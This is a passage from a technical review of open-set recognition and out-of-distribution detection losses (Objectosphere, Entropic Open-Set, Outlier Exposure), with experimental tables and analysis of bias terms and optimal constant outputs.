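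A larger experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a 1,024-feature layer and the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known ones. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into broader categories, half of which supplied the background examples, while the other half supplied 4,500 unknown images. A further test used 26,032 house-number images from SVHN.

This experiment also introduced a different score. Instead of thresholding the class probability alone, Dhamija and colleagues multiplied it by the feature magnitude:

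$$\text{score}_c(x) = p_c(x)\,\|F(x)\|$$

All the classes share the same F, so multiplying by it never changes which class comes first for an image, but it can change how different images rank against each other. If only the probability counts, an unknown image with a probability of 0.995 and a magnitude of 15 outranks a known one with a probability of 0.990 and a magnitude of 40. With the new score, the known image gets 39.6 and the unknown one 14.9. This can help because magnitudes can still differ a lot when probabilities bunch together near 1.

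| Unknown inputs | Method | 0.01% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Cross-entropy | 0.192 | 0.295 | 0.460 | 0.647 |
| | Background class | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.698 |
| | Entropic Open-Set | 0.107 | 0.234 | 0.428 | 0.621 |
| | Objectosphere | 0.186 | 0.339 | 0.507 | 0.689 |
| | Objectosphere, scaled score | 0.255 | 0.390 | 0.545 | 0.701 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen half | Cross-entropy | – | 0.071 | 0.234 | 0.514 |
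| | Background class | – | 0.160 | 0.343 | 0.605 |
| | Entropic Open-Set | – | 0.178 | 0.350 | 0.586 |
| | Objectosphere | – | 0.187 | 0.360 | 0.635 |
| | Objectosphere, scaled score | – | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.665 |

The results on house numbers are much less favourable to uniform outputs than those on digits. The Entropic Open-Set loss does worse than plain cross-entropy at every FPR. Photographs of other objects may be a poor background for house numbers, but that cannot fully explain the result, because a classifier with a background class was trained on the same photographs and did slightly better than cross-entropy.

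Objectosphere beats the Entropic Open-Set loss in every column, as expected if the extra term matters more with 1,024 features than with two. But the two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. With the ordinary score, Objectosphere does worse than the background class on house numbers at the lowest and highest FPR. It is clearly better only with the scaled score, which did not help on the two-feature network.

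It is unclear how much of this final gain depends on the loss, because the table has no scaled version of the other methods. Multiplying by the magnitude might also improve a plain network, since known inputs had longer vectors in the plain digit network too. At an FPR of 1% on CIFAR-100, the new loss raises CCR from 0.234 to 0.360 without scaling, and scaling adds another 0.073.

Developers who use a library should check which magnitude its score multiplies by. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.objectosphere* implements the 2018 formula for the training loss, but its score multiplies the top probability by the length of the logit vector instead of the length of the feature vector F. These lengths can differ considerably, because any part of F at right angles to all the class weights lengthens F without changing the logits.

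### Choosing the parameters and the background

The best value of ξ depends on the natural scale of the features. The library's default of 1 would have almost no effect on a network like the digit network above, where the known vectors were already dozens of units long. A very large ξ stretches all the features, including those of unknown inputs, and can interfere with the learning rate. Dhamija and colleagues recommend choosing ξ and λ by training with about half of the background classes and testing on the rest. This avoids tuning on the unknown inputs, but trying three values of each parameter would require nine training runs. They acknowledge the extra training and that the magnitude terms make training harder.

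No setting of ξ and λ can make up for badly chosen background examples, such as the photographs that left the digit network unprotected against letters. Dhamija and colleagues compare letters, which were more useful as background examples, to hard negatives, the training examples that most resemble the target and that a network learns the most from. By that reasoning, developers should pick background examples as close to the known classes as possible. In later work on bacteria, this advice seemed to fail in one case.

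### Chemicals and bacteria

Raman spectroscopy identifies a substance by shining a laser on it and recording how the scattered light shifts in energy, which gives a spectrum characteristic of that substance. In *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach*, Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues (2021) collected spectra of 40 chemicals. They used 20 amino acids as the known classes and randomly split the other 20 chemicals into ten background classes and ten left out of training.

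They used a 26-layer network and averaged the predictions of five training runs. With plain cross-entropy and a strict cut-off of 0.99, the network still accepted 10.0% of the unseen spectra and rejected 7.0% of the amino acid spectra. With the Entropic Open-Set loss and a cut-off of 0.93, it accepted no unseen spectra, mislabelled no amino acid spectra and rejected 2.37% of them. With Objectosphere and a cut-off of 0.91, it made neither error and rejected only 0.26% of the amino acid spectra.

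The magnitude terms helped more here than in most of the 2018 experiments, but the test was easy in some respects. Each chemical's spectra came from a map of a tiny area, and five sixths of the spectra were used for training, so the test spectra were probably very similar to the training ones. The cut-offs also appear to be the values at which false positives on the unseen chemicals reached zero, and a laboratory could not know those values in advance.

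Their formula differs slightly from the original. For known classes, it uses max(β − ‖F‖², 0) without squaring the result, and α replaces λ. The gradient below the threshold is then −2αF, so the push is weakest for the shortest vectors, where the original's is strongest, and it stops abruptly at a length of √β.

Balytskyi, Kalashnyk and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Open-World Bacterial Raman Spectra Identification by Feature Regularization for Improved Resilience*, moved to a noisier dataset with 30 classes of bacteria and yeasts. Ten common classes were always known and another ten, including antibiotic-resistant strains, were never in training. The remaining ten formed two groups of five. One group was similar to the known classes and the other more distinct, by the authors' judgement. For each known class they set a threshold strict enough to exclude every unseen spectrum and every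 misclassification, and measured the share of known spectra that still passed. Without either extra group, a plain network passed 40.3%. Adding one group changed the result for the ten known classes as follows:

| Extra group | As additional known classes, cross-entropy | As background, Entropic Open-Set | As background, Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 46.7% | 42.3% | – |
| Distinct | 30.9% | 46.7% | 51.8% |

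For the similar group, teaching the network the five additional classes worked better than training it to give uniform outputs on them. Balytskyi and colleagues explain that the network otherwise has to recognise some spectra while ignoring nearly identical ones. The same conflict arises between a handwritten zero and the letter O, but here it involves whole classes.

The distinct group may have worked well because it resembled the unknown inputs, rather than because it differed from the known ones. It contains species of *Staphylococcus*, *Streptococcus* and *Klebsiella*, and nine of the ten unseen classes belong to those genera, while none of the ten shares a genus with the similar group. Using both groups as background with the Entropic Open-Set loss gave 48.1%, no worse than the distinct group alone, which is also evidence against the idea that similar background examples are always harmful.

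Objectosphere's advantage over Entropic Open-Set was also unstable. When the similar group joined the known classes and the distinct group served as background, networks trained with the two losses accepted 55.4% and 55.5% of the spectra from all 15 known classes, compared with 45.1% for the plain network.

### Faces on a watchlist

A watchlist system compares faces on camera with a short list of wanted people, and most passers-by are not on the list. False alarms can lead to innocent people being detained, so the system needs a very low FPR. In *Watchlist Adaptation*, Günther, Dhamija and Boult (2020) kept an existing face network and trained a few additional layers on its features with the Objectosphere loss. They tested it on UCCS, a dataset of surveillance images of college students. The loss reduced the feature magnitudes of unknown faces and of objects that the face detector had mistaken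 for faces. A similarity function designed for these features worked much better than the network's class predictions, and the system outperformed the original face network by a large margin.

In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) tested the approach more widely. Their added network had two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units and took its input from one of three pretrained face networks (VGGFace2, AFFFE or ArcFace). They set ξ to 1 and λ to 0.01, which gave the best results on UCCS, and used the same values on LFW, which contains mostly good-quality photographs, and IJB-C, which includes blurred video frames. The background faces for UCCS and LFW came from within each dataset, and those for IJB-C came from LFW.

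At an FPR of 1%, the share of images of listed people that the system matched correctly was:

| Test set | Face network | Original features | Cross-entropy | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | VGGFace2 | 0.909 | 0.782 | 0.821 | 0.839 |
| | AFFFE | 0.697 | 0.390 | 0.667 | 0.679 |
| | ArcFace | 0.995 | 0.823 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| UCCS | VGGFace2 | 0.449 | 0.547 | 0.572 | 0.564 |
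| | AFFFE | 0.643 | 0.558 | 0.670 | 0.660 |
| | ArcFace | 0.701 | 0.660 | 0.713 | 0.724 |
| IJB-C | VGGFace2 | 0.322 | 0.326 | 0.377 | 0.263 |
| | AFFFE | 0.412 | 0.175 | 0.337 | 0.279 |
| | ArcFace | 0.772 | 0.449 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

Objectosphere improves on the original features only on UCCS. On LFW, which has three training images per person, no added network helps. On IJB-C, Objectosphere performs well below both the original features and the Entropic Open-Set loss. With ArcFace, the gaps are as large as 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

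The way the system compares faces probably explains part of this. Vareto and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between two feature vectors, so the final score ignored the lengths that Objectosphere had shaped during training. They mention trying similarity functions that include length and setting them aside because of unresolved problems. Their experiments therefore test how the loss affects feature direction, without the scaled score that produced its clearest gains on CIFAR-10.

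Vareto and colleagues attribute their IJB-C results to using LFW faces as the background, which they consider the wrong choice. When they replaced them with faces from a second IJB-C list, the feature magnitudes of listed and unlisted people separated better, and the losses that use background examples performed better. But the people on that second list were also the unknown people in the test, so this measures how well the classifier rejects people it already saw as background in training. They present the result as an upper reference point and say that a real watchlist would rarely have such data.

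Image quality also affects magnitude. The good LFW photographs produced long feature vectors and the poorer IJB-C images short ones. A system that rejects faces with short vectors could therefore reject a blurred image of someone who is on the list.

### When the system must learn what it rejects

*Fast and Automatic Object Registration for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Manufacturing* (2022) describes an adaptation of the loss for object detection, called "intraspread-objectosphere" loss. It combines the magnitude terms with another component to reduce false detections of unknown objects. The training set includes some unknown objects as additional background. Researchers have also applied the original loss to road scene segmentation.

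Some systems must also learn new classes from the unknown inputs they reject. A program that attributes texts to authors might set aside texts by unfamiliar writers, group them by writer and then learn each writer as a new class. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) argues that Objectosphere makes this harder because it gives the examples of all unknown classes features of small magnitude. At F = 0, texts by two different unknown writers would have identical features.

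In a wide network, the Entropic Open-Set loss allows the features of two unknown classes to lie far apart along directions that keep the logits equal. Objectosphere limits this separation by penalising the magnitude of those features. A developer who needs to reject unknown inputs and sort them later could take the features from an earlier layer, where the magnitude penalty does not apply directly, although training may still reduce the differences between classes there.

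## Bias terms and what a network outputs when its features vanish

The Objectosphere loss relies on a zero feature vector giving a uniform output, which Dhamija and colleagues proved only for a last layer without bias terms. Standard software libraries add biases to linear layers by default, so a developer has to remove them deliberately. If they remain, WF drops out of z = WF + b at F = 0, and the output depends on the biases alone:

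$$p = \text{softmax}(b)$$

If a network with three classes and biases of (2, 0, 0) shrank the features of every background example to zero, it would give the first class a probability of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. Biases of (2, 2, 2) would give all three classes equal probability, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

How much the biases harm detection depends on the score. A developer who thresholds the largest probability would accept these inputs at any cut-off below 0.79. The scaled score from the CIFAR-10 experiments multiplies that probability by the feature magnitude, so it is zero at F = 0 regardless of the biases.

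### Where the two penalties conflict

When the biases are unequal, a uniform output requires a feature vector that cancels the differences between them, and the zero vector does not. On a background example, the gradient of the Objectosphere loss with respect to F is:

$$\nabla_F J_R = W^\top\left(p - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\right) + 2\lambda F$$

Here **1** is a vector of C ones. The first term comes from the uniform-target loss and the second from the magnitude penalty. At F = 0 the second term is zero, but the first generally is not, because softmax(b) is not uniform. At a feature vector that gives a uniform output, only the second term is nonzero. The minimum therefore lies between that vector and F = 0.

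Suppose that there are three features, each logit equals one feature plus its bias, and the biases stay at (2, 0, 0). The shortest feature vector with a uniform output is (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3), which makes every logit 2/3. Adding the magnitude penalty moves the minimum toward zero:

| λ | Length of F at the minimum | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shortest solution) | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1.54 | 0.36 |
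| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

A stronger magnitude penalty makes this network more confident on background examples, which is the opposite of the penalty's purpose. The conflict is worse if the features pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The shortest solution is then (0, 2, 2), with a length of 2.83.

Training also changes the biases, and background examples push them toward equality. The gradient of the uniform-target loss with respect to b is p − 1/C, the same as for the logits. At F = 0 and b = (2, 0, 0), it is about (0.45, −0.23, −0.23). One descent step of size 1 changes the biases to (1.55, 0.23, 0.23) and lowers the largest probability from 0.79 to 0.65. Further steps shrink the gaps between the biases until they are equal.

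Labelled examples can keep the biases unequal, but they have less effect as the network learns. Once it classifies them correctly with high confidence, p is close to the target for nearly all of them, and the background examples largely determine the biases. The conflict should therefore be most serious when background examples are few or have little weight, or when a developer freezes the last layer and trains only the layers before it.

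### The optimal constant solution

A network trained without background examples has no such pressure toward equal biases. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied what ordinary networks output as their inputs become less like the training data. They found that the outputs often approach a constant close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that minimises the training loss if the network ignores its input:

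$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

With cross-entropy, the average gradient over the training set is p − π, where π is the vector of class frequencies, so the OCS is p = π. With squared error, the OCS is the average label. Kang and colleagues also used a Gaussian loss, for which the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Its OCS is the mean and standard deviation of the labels over the whole training set, and this standard deviation is usually much larger than the uncertainty about any one training example.

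The experiments trained networks on eight datasets. Six had discrete labels: CIFAR-10, a 200-class part of ImageNet, household objects from OfficeHome, two sets of ImageNet categories called BREEDS, and Amazon reviews. The other two, skin lesion images and faces, had continuous labels. The test inputs included photographs with added noise or blur, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes, subclasses missing from training, and reviews by new users.

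To measure how far each test set lay from the training data, Kang and colleagues trained a second, simple classifier to tell the two apart. For images, this was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. The OOD score was the average probability it gave to test images being test images. A score of 0.5 means it could not separate the two sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. A high score shows that the test set is easy to distinguish from the training data, but the network may still classify it well. For example, a test set containing only the red cars from the training data could score highly.

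They then compared each network's outputs with its OCS, using KL divergence for cross-entropy and Gaussian models and squared distance for the rest. For balanced classes, a smaller KL divergence means a more uniform output. Outputs moved closer to the OCS as the OOD score rose, for all three losses and for both image and text networks.

A classifier's output would also become more uniform if all its logits shrank toward zero, even with no tendency toward the OCS. But shrinking outputs would not explain why models trained with a Gaussian loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10 predicted higher variance as the inputs became more unlike the training data.

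This is only indirect evidence about inputs from unknown classes, because Kang and colleagues assumed that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a noisy photograph of a car is still labeled as a car. For the Amazon reviews, they also kept only the test examples that the network misclassified, to increase the shift. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could move the outputs toward the OCS even if the reviewers stayed the same.

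The digit experiments of Dhamija and colleagues did use unknown classes, and they show that the effect can be partial. Without background training, the average entropy was higher on Devanagari characters than on digits, but the increase was only about a seventh of the gap between the entropy on digits and the entropy of the OCS. Kang and colleagues also report that the outputs moved away from the OCS on some inputs, including adversarial ones.

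### How the input's influence fades

Kang and colleagues explain the trend with two findings: unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, and the constants that remain give an output close to the optimal constant solution (OCS). They tested both findings on a four-layer MNIST network with rotated digits and a CIFAR-10 network with noisy images.

At each layer, they measured the squared length of the weights' output vector before the bias is added, and divided its average on altered images by its average on normal ones. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased. They attribute the fall to the direction of the features. A trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions in its input space, and the features of familiar images lie mostly along them. The features of altered images lay less along those directions, so the weights produced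 a smaller output.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" tested what the bias terms produce on their own by replacing the signal at one of the last layers with zero and running the rest of the network, so that only the biases from that layer onward contributed to the output. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored, in both a cross-entropy model and a squared-error model. The same pattern appeared in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches and renditions.

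A theoretical analysis covers a much simpler case, a ReLU network with no biases and two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Training minimises the exponential loss e^(−yf), where y is the label and f is the network's single output, by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The analysis also assumes that the trained network is deeper and wider than some network that could achieve yf of at least 1 on every training example.

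Training of this kind favours small weights. In a deep network, small weights favour matrices that respond mainly to one direction, which mathematicians call nearly rank one. Theorem 4.1 concerns inputs whose features have an average length of at most ε along that direction in some layer. For a network with L layers, it bounds their average output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,|f(x)| \lesssim C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

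C₀ and C₂ are constants, and C₀ is at least 1. Kang and colleagues hypothesize, but the theorem does not establish, that unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction. They reason that nothing in training aligns such inputs with it.

The bound is also weaker than its description suggests. As L grows, the second term in the bracket approaches 1 instead of 0, so the bound approaches C₀(ε + 1). Training examples have outputs of at least 1 in magnitude, so the bound does not require unfamiliar inputs to have smaller outputs. An earlier line of the proof has a tighter expression that does approach 0, but the last step replaces it with this looser one. The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of how outputs could shrink than as a guarantee that they do.

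Proposition 4.2 adds a single bias to the last layer. If training converges in direction, meaning that the proportions between the parameters settle while their overall size keeps growing, then:

$$\hat{b} \propto \sum_{k} y_k$$

The sum includes only the margin points, the training examples with the smallest value of yf. Suppose 800 of 1,000 training examples are positive. If eight of ten margin points are also positive, the sum is 6 and the bias favours the positive class, as the OCS does. If only five are positive, the sum and the bias are both zero. The bias therefore matches the OCS only if the margin points have class proportions similar to those of the training set.

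Even then, the proposition gives only the sign of the bias, so it cannot identify the OCS value, which for the exponential loss is half the log of the ratio between the two class sizes, about 0.69 here. The trained networks' close match to the OCS is an experimental result that the theory only partly explains.

### Choosing the default output

If unfamiliar inputs move a network's output toward its OCS, a developer can choose a loss whose OCS is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that could classify an image or abstain. The reward was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option, then chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

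On CIFAR-10, a network that ignores the image is right one time in ten whichever class it chooses, so the OCS for each class is:

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The OCS for abstaining is 0, the highest value, so a network that reverts to the OCS abstains. Kang and colleagues compared this reward-predicting network with an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. The reward-predicting network abstained more often as the images differed more from the training data, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar average rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the shift increased.

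The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training and it had no threshold for rejection. With these rewards, choosing a class with probability p earns 5p − 4 on average, so a well-calibrated classifier should abstain whenever p is below 0.8. The third method, which Kang and colleagues call an oracle, applied such a threshold after calibration on the shifted test data. It served as an upper bound, and they do not claim that reward prediction is the best method. The experiment shows that the loss influences the default action, but it does not show that reward prediction is better than an ordinary threshold.

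Whether the default is cautious also depends on the rewards. If the penalty for a wrong answer on CIFAR-10 were 0.05 instead of 4, guessing any class would earn 0.055 on average, and the OCS would be to guess rather than abstain. Class imbalance can have the same effect. With the original rewards, always choosing a class that makes up 90% of the data earns 0.5 on average, so a network that reverts to its OCS would choose that class for an unfamiliar image.

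### Unbalanced classes

For cross-entropy, the OCS is uniform only if every class has the same number of training examples. Suppose a wildlife camera's classifier is trained on photographs of which 80% show deer, 10% foxes and 10% badgers. Its OCS is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Biases of (2.08, 0, 0) produce this output at F = 0, and the earlier example of (2, 0, 0) is close to these values. The classifier would therefore assign an 80% probability of deer to a photograph of a plastic bag that activates none of its features.

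The class weights that Palechor and colleagues used with a background class would also make the OCS uniform here. But each fox photograph would then count eight times as much as a deer photograph, so a few mislabelled or unusual fox photographs would have a large influence.

Background examples with uniform targets also move the OCS. If there are r background examples for every labelled photograph, the best constant probability for deer is:

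$$\frac{0.8 + r/3}{1 + r}$$

This is 57% with equal numbers of animal and background examples, and 38% with nine times as many background examples. A network that can tell background examples from animals doesn't have to end up at these values, but they indicate how much the uniform target has to counteract.

Data is long-tailed when a few classes have many examples and many classes have few. Some work on such data still uses the uniform target, including *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) calls the uniform distribution "an ineffective prior" for long-tailed data and adds a background class instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (2023) also recommends a background class and cites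 a large gap in performance. This reverses the digit results, where the uniform-target loss clearly outperformed a background class.

The OCS may explain part of the reversal. If the wildlife classifier had a background class and as many background examples as animal photographs, its OCS would be 40% deer, 5% fox, 5% badger and 50% background. The classifier would then assign an input with no recognisable features to the background class by default, and the imbalance among the animals would matter less.

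Another option is to keep the C outputs and replace the uniform target with the class frequencies:

$$L_\pi = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \log p_c$$

The gradient with respect to logit k is then p_k − π_k. If the biases already reproduce the class frequencies, F = 0 minimises both this loss and the magnitude penalty, so they no longer conflict. But in the wildlife example, a rejected input would have a largest probability of 0.8, so the developer could no longer use that probability as the score.

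Dividing each probability by the class frequency gives the default output a score of 1 and a fox with a probability of 0.9 a score of 9. Even a clear photograph of a deer could not score above 1.25, because the probability cannot exceed 1. Class-frequency targets would therefore solve the problem with the biases but leave little difference in score between unknown inputs and the most common class.

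### Removing the bias

Removing the bias from the last layer is the simplest way to guarantee a uniform output at F = 0. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* when they studied how feature lengths develop during training. They trained a small convolutional network on six CIFAR-10 classes without background examples and used the other four classes as unknown inputs. One version of the network had 128 features, and the other had two so that the features could be plotted. Without a bias, all class boundaries run outward from the origin, which makes the plot easier to read.

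The images' feature vectors all started at similar lengths, but those of known classes grew much more during training than those of unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues attribute this to the effect of hard training examples. Lengthening the vector of an easy example lowers the loss, but lengthening the vector of an example that the network may misclassify also raises the logits of wrong classes. With two features, the only way to lower those logits is to shorten the vector. With 128 features there are other ways, but the vectors of known and unknown classes still came to differ in length. The network probably processes unknown images much like hard examples, so their vectors stay short as well.

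Vaze and colleagues then used feature length alone as the score for rejecting unknown images, and reported that it performed "remarkably well". This supports using feature length as a score even without a loss that shapes it. They had removed the bias to make the features easier to interpret, and trained no matching network with biases in that analysis, so the result does not show that removing the bias improves rejection.

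They also recommend thresholding the largest logit instead of the largest probability, since softmax discards much of the information about magnitude. This raised AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936 on the standard benchmark with six known CIFAR-10 classes, but only from 0.827 to 0.830 on TinyImageNet. In one TinyImageNet comparison, the largest logit gave a higher AUROC but a lower open-set classification rate, a measure that also counts whether accepted images get the right label. Biases also affect the largest logit, which equals the largest bias when F = 0.

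Whether a classifier needs biases depends on its loss. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, compared softmax cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability. They scaled all feature and class weight vectors to length 1 and multiplied their dot products by a factor γ. Their formula subtracts a bias for each class from that class's logit.

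They prove that, for balanced classes, the softmax loss reaches its minimum only when the biases are equal, and that their common value can be any number. In their experiments, the final biases stayed close to their average starting value, which was 0 in one network and 5 in another. Ignoring the biases of trained networks changed CIFAR-10 test accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points when γ was 2 or more. At γ = 0.5, where logits were so small that slight differences between biases mattered, ignoring the biases raised the softmax network's accuracy from 44.2% to 46.9%. The biases therefore appear to contribute little to the accuracy of softmax classifiers with balanced classes.

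The binary loss reaches its minimum only when the biases subtract one particular value from every logit. With ten classes and γ = 8, that value is 4.67. The right class then has a logit of 3.33 and a probability of 97%, while each wrong class has a probability of 0.4%. Without the biases, the right class would get nearly 100%, but each wrong class would get 29%. An accuracy test cannot reveal this problem because the ranking of the classes would not change.

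The binary loss also reverses the effect of biases when features vanish. The unit-length vectors in these experiments cannot vanish, but if a similar network allowed F = 0, a bias of 4.67 would give every class a probability of 0.9%, a clear rejection even without training toward a uniform target. Without biases, every class would get 50%. Removing the bias therefore makes sense for a softmax classifier that shrinks features but would be a mistake for a binary one.

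### Constants in the earlier layers

Removing the last bias leaves the biases of the hidden layers in place. If h is the output of the layer before F and b′ is that layer's bias, then:

$$F = \text{ReLU}(W'h + b')$$

When h vanishes, F becomes ReLU(b′), which may not be zero. Suppose b′ is (2, 0, 0) and each logit equals one feature. The logits are then (2, 0, 0), and the first class again gets 79%, so a network can have a default class even if its last layer has no bias. Kang and colleagues found that the signal fades over several layers and that the biases of those layers together approximate the OCS.

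A network could recreate the missing bias. A feature that is always 1, with class weights of (2, 0, 0), has the same effect as a bias of (2, 0, 0). Ordinary cross-entropy does nothing to prevent this, but the magnitude penalty pushes such a feature toward zero on background examples. Hidden biases can also help produce F = 0. If every component of b′ is negative, the ReLU sets each feature to zero unless the input activates it strongly enough.

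The normalisation layers in many networks add further constants. Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's training average, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, so an input of zero usually produces a nonzero output. Layer normalisation instead subtracts each vector's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation, which makes vectors that differ only in magnitude, such as (3, 1, −4) and (0.03, 0.01, −0.04), almost identical.

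Kang and colleagues nevertheless found similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is possible because they measured the signal after multiplication by the next layer's weights. A vector of normal length still produces a weak signal if it points in a direction that those weights map close to zero.

The position of a normalisation layer matters more for the Objectosphere loss, because this loss directly penalises the length of the feature vector F. If F has 512 features and comes directly from layer normalisation without a learned scale or shift, its length is about 22.6 for almost every input, so the penalty can barely change it. With a learned scale, training could reduce the penalty by shortening the vectors of background examples, but this would also shorten those of known classes.

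## Outlier Exposure with large auxiliary datasets

Most of the background sets so far were small and chosen for the task, such as handwritten letters for a digit network. Developers often cannot predict what unknown inputs will look like, so they may prefer background examples that are as varied as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues took this approach in 2018 with Outlier Exposure, which applies the uniform-target loss to very large and varied collections of photographs or text. Their comparison with generated images was a small part of their experiments.

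### Two batches and a weight

For a classifier, the loss is the same as Lee and colleagues' confidence loss apart from a constant, with the weight now called λ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{background}}\left[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c\right]$$

Each training step averages the first term over a batch of labelled examples and the second over a batch of background examples, then updates all the weights. Unlike in the Entropic Open-Set loss, the balance between the two terms therefore depends on λ and not on the total number of background examples.

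Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They chose these values using artificial validation images, such as random noise, averages of two training images, and training images cut into 16 squares and shuffled. They did not use the test datasets for tuning, so one objection to Lee and colleagues' results does not apply here.

In most experiments, they started from a trained classifier. For CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide Residual Network, a standard image network, for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it with background photographs for ten more at a much lower learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the labelled images, so fine-tuning ended long before it had gone through the background collection, and many experiments used only about 1% of it.

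Classifiers trained with auxiliary images from the start rejected out-of-distribution inputs more reliably than classifiers fine-tuned with them, but training took more time and sometimes more memory. On CIFAR-10, training with the images from the start also cut the classification error from 5.16% to 4.26%, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 5.27%.

The background examples must not overlap with the unknown inputs in the test, or the test would only measure memorization of the training examples. For their main image collection, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains small photographs from the web, and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the images in the standard 1,000-class version.

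### The 2018 results

The false alarm rate in these experiments is the share of known inputs that the network wrongly rejects when the threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones. Averaged over eight or nine sets of unknown inputs for each classifier, fine-tuning changed the results as follows:

| Known classes | Background | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
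| SVHN (house numbers) | Tiny Images | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

These averages include random noise and computer-generated blobs, which are much easier to reject than photographs of related things. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate fell from 14.4% to 0.7% for Gaussian noise, but only from 43.5% to 28.0% for CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown inputs, the rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For the scene classifier, the false alarm rate on 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene hardly changed (87.3% before, 87.5% after). ImageNet consists mostly of pictures of objects, so training on it probably did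 little to help the network tell unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones.

Outlier Exposure cut the house-number classifier's false alarm rate for photographed letters and other characters from 6.4% to 0.1%, whereas photographs did not help a network reject letters in the digit experiments of Dhamija and colleagues. The Tiny Images are far more varied than the photographs in those experiments, and some may contain text. The task was also easier, because the plain classifier already rejected most of the letters.

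Training with Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary data also improved detection in three text classifiers. At a threshold that catches 90% of unknown texts, the false alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup topics, from 43.5% to 0.8% for one of question types, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The same uniform target works for a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or character. For models trained on one collection of English text and tested on other sources such as emails and weblogs, the false alarm rate fell from 48.5% to 1.0% at the word level, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% at the character level.

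The Tiny Images results are now mostly of historical interest. As Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues explain in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the dataset's creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced it with almost nine million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to the same size, and the results were noticeably worse. With CIFAR-10 as the training task and CIFAR-100 images as the outliers at test time, FPR95 was 26.1% for the network trained with Tiny Images and 54.1% for the one trained with OpenImages. Plain networks had FPR95s of 62.9% and 60.4% in the two sets of experiments, which used slightly different training methods.

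They attribute the difference to the CIFAR images having come from Tiny Images. Removing the CIFAR images left the two sets with no images in common, but other photographs of the same kinds of things probably remained. The better result may therefore partly measure how well the network rejects new images of classes it has already seen as background.

### The ideal output of the combined loss

An input can look plausible both as a member of a known class and as a background example, and the two parts of the loss then ask for different outputs. The compromise has a simple formula. Let d_known(x) be the density of an input x among the labelled examples and d_back(x) its density among the background examples. The weighted probability that x is a known-class input is:

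$$q(x) = \frac{d_{\text{known}}(x)}{d_{\text{known}}(x) + \lambda\, d_{\text{back}}(x)}$$

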